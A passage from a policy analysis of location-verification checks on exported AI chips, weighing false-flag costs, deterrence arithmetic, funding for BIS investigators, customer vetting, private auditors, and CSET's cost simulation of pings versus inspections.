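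If an owner spent four hours on each false flag, at $100 an hour, the 1,980 false flags would cost owners about $790,000. If a new set appeared every week, the cost would be $41 million a year, more than three times that of the most expensive landmark network. At that cost, Hoefer's objection would be valid for a system that treated each flagged chip as a separate case.

But inspectors visit buildings, so it makes more sense to group the flags by site. Suppose the 100,000 chips are registered at 500 sites with 200 chips each, and the diverted chips are all the chips registered at five of those sites. Each of the five would produce about 180 flags. If false flags were scattered at random, a lawful site would produce about four, and the chance of even one lawful site reaching 20 would be tiny. An inspector who ignored every site with fewer than 20 flags would be left with only the five sites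 whose chips were diverted.

False flags would be more clustered than this, because a changed firewall or a failed internet connection affects a whole building. In the worst case, all 1,980 would come from about ten sites that had gone silent together, leaving the inspector with 15 suspicious sites, five of them real cases. The share of real cases would be back to about a third, but the inspector would have to explain 15 silent buildings instead of 2,880 silent chips. A telephone call and a check with the internet provider might settle several of them before anyone had to travel. Owners would save time too, since one explanation could cover 200 chips.

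Grouping needs a register that ties each chip to a declared site, because timing alone is too coarse to separate neighbouring data centres.

The check also works much better against large diversions than small ones. If smugglers took a single eight-chip server from each of 125 sites, each site would produce about 11 flags, and an inspector using a threshold of 20 would miss almost all of the sites. A lower threshold would catch some of them, along with a few lawful sites. But the smugglers would need a dishonest owner or employee at each of the 125 sites, which would make the scheme harder to keep secret. Missing such cases may be tolerable, since Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as breaking up large rings and says that preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

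### An illustration of deterrence

A flag can also affect a smuggler who has not yet placed an order. Suppose smuggling a batch of chips brings a profit of 0.5 times their cost if nobody catches the smuggler, and a loss of 1.5 times their cost otherwise, because the smuggler loses the chips and pays a penalty as well. If *p* is the chance of being caught, then

expected profit = 0.5 × (1 − *p*) − 1.5 × *p* = 0.5 − 2*p*

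A smuggler who buys a batch of chips for $80 million and sells it for $120 million makes $40 million. If being caught would mean losing $120 million, the smuggler breaks even when the chance of being caught is 25%.

With these figures, a check that raised the chance of being caught from 10% to 20% would cut the expected profit from smuggling by two-thirds but not eliminate it. Raising the chance from 20% to 30% would turn the profit into a loss. How much a location check deters smuggling therefore depends on how well the rest of enforcement already works.

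Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, but that does not put smugglers at the break-even point, because "caught" in the formula means losing the money. Epoch AI's count of detected cases includes allegations in press reports, which can appear after a smuggler has sold the chips and kept the profit.

A flag is only the first step towards that. If the check flags 90% of diverted batches, BIS investigates half of the flagged ones, and half of those investigations end in a penalty, then the chance of being caught is

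0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%

That falls just short of the 25% needed. Flagging every diverted batch would raise the figure only to 25%. If BIS investigated two-thirds of the flags instead of half, the figure would reach 30%. Avellar and Grunewald likewise say that verification has to be paired with investigations and enforcement.

The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of it. In general, a smuggler breaks even when

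*p* = gain / (gain + loss)

| Loss if caught, as a multiple of the chips' cost | Chance of being caught at which a 0.5 gain breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 14% |

The first row resembles a shell company that has already sold the chips and has no assets to seize. No realistic location check would deter its owners unless the authorities could reach them personally. The last row resembles a neocloud that hopes to keep buying chips for years and would lose its supply if caught. Nvidia could enforce the rules against such a company more effectively than BIS. But Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has not yet said what will happen to operators that refuse to run Fleet Intelligence.

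Smugglers could also raise their prices to cover the risk. With a 30% chance of being caught, the smuggler in the example needs a markup of about 64% to break even, up from 50%. A chip that cost $30,000 would have to sell for around $49,300 instead of $45,000, and a Chinese laboratory with a fixed budget could buy about 9% fewer chips. That would be a modest benefit to the United States, but it would not stop a buyer with government money. Nobody can calculate the actual deterrent effect, because smugglers' margins and their estimates of the risk are unknown.

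### The same money spent on people

Critics of the check often say they would rather strengthen BIS. CSIS recommends more investigators, officers stationed in transit countries, better software for analysing supply chains, and joint investigations with authorities in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS needs the help. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department audit found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up.

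The administration requested $450 million for 1,077 positions in fiscal 2027, or about $418,000 per position, including offices, computers and the staff who handle licences. At that rate, the annual cost of the landmark network would pay for 6 to 30 positions. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act implies roughly $200,000 to $240,000 a year for each extra employee. At that rate, the same money would pay for 10 to 60.

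Thirty more people would make a difference to BIS, which recently had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. But the most expensive landmark network would cost less than 3% of the budget request, so giving it up would not transform the agency. Avellar and Grunewald say that even the full $450 million "would not fully resolve" BIS's shortage of resources, which they attribute partly to outdated technology. CSET notes that Bloomberg has reported on staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS, and an agency that still has vacancies to fill cannot immediately use extra money to add investigators.

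Avellar and Grunewald expect chipmakers to pay for the landmarks, while taxpayers fund BIS. If Congress dropped the location check, Nvidia would save money but BIS would not receive any more. Congress could raise the same $12.5 million for BIS by charging $125 on each of 100,000 exported chips.

In the example of the 500 sites, an officer who visited sites at random would find a diverted stock about once in every 100 visits. An officer who visited only the 15 flagged sites would find one about once in every three, even if false flags came from whole buildings. This comparison overstates the benefit of the check, because BIS does not choose sites at random and a good informant may do better than any flag. But it suggests that spending on the check would make each officer much more productive, though officers would still be needed to investigate the flags.

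Officers can also discover what a location ping can't show, such as who controls a shell company or who rents a neocloud's chips. If BIS could not afford both officers and a location check at first, it would probably do better to start with officers, because they can work from tips and trade records until the check exists.

### Customer checks and private auditors

Customer checks can stop a sale before the chips leave. A compliance department stopped the order for 750 servers by phony Thai buyers, whereas a location check could have helped only after delivery. In the Indian case, someone might reasonably have asked why a pharmaceutical company wanted 8,000 AI chips. Asking would have taken very little effort, although it would not have settled the matter, because drug companies do use AI.

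Hoefer's top alternatives are customer vetting and closer oversight of resellers. But vetting ends with the sale, and his complaint about burdens applies equally to it, because honest buyers have to fill in forms that smugglers simply forge.

Private auditors would increase the number of people checking for diversion without adding to the government payroll. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and Aarne, suggests requiring importers of certain goods to hire a for-profit audit firm accredited and overseen by BIS. The firm would be responsible for detecting possible diversion through on-site inspections and other methods. Competition should encourage firms to find cheaper and better ways to check.

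The scheme would take time to set up. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the importer pays the firm that is supposed to catch it. A smuggler would look for the most lenient auditor, and an auditor who reported clients too readily might lose business. BIS could re-inspect a random sample of the sites each firm had inspected and withdraw accreditation from firms that failed to notice missing chips, or it could assign auditors itself. Either remedy would need BIS staff, though far fewer than inspecting every site.

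Audits would probably cost honest importers more than pings do, since somebody has to travel to the site. To keep its prices down, an audit firm might well use pings for routine checks and visit only when a ping failed.

### CSET's verdict

CSET's study comes closest to a full answer on value for money. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET also expects pings to scale better as the number of chips grows, which makes sense because a landmark, unlike an inspector, can test another thousand chips at almost no cost.

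Such a lopsided result is good evidence against relying on inspections alone. But the simulation compared only pings and inspections, so it does not show that pings are a better use of money than customer checks, more investigators or informants. Running many scenarios also would not make the result more reliable if they all shared a mistaken assumption about how smugglers respond.

CSET recommends a ping-based system, with a small number of inspections to follow up leads. Nvidia similarly combines Fleet Intelligence with site visits.

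CSET cautiously favours location verification. It concludes that the check would improve enforcement by generating leads and imposing costs on smugglers, but that its shortcomings limit its effectiveness and "ultimate net value". CSET does not tell Congress to require the check, and says it wants to help policymakers decide "whether and how" to pursue one. R Street Institute, which is much more hostile to the idea, complains that researchers have shown the system to be feasible but have done little work on its trade-offs. CSET's cost comparison is an exception, though it leaves much of that work undone.

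CSET proposes a trial period, after which BIS would either require the best methods or leave the choice open. The trial could supply some of the missing evidence, but Nvidia could already publish how often lawful chips enrolled in Fleet Intelligence fail the check and how many of those failures a phone call explains.
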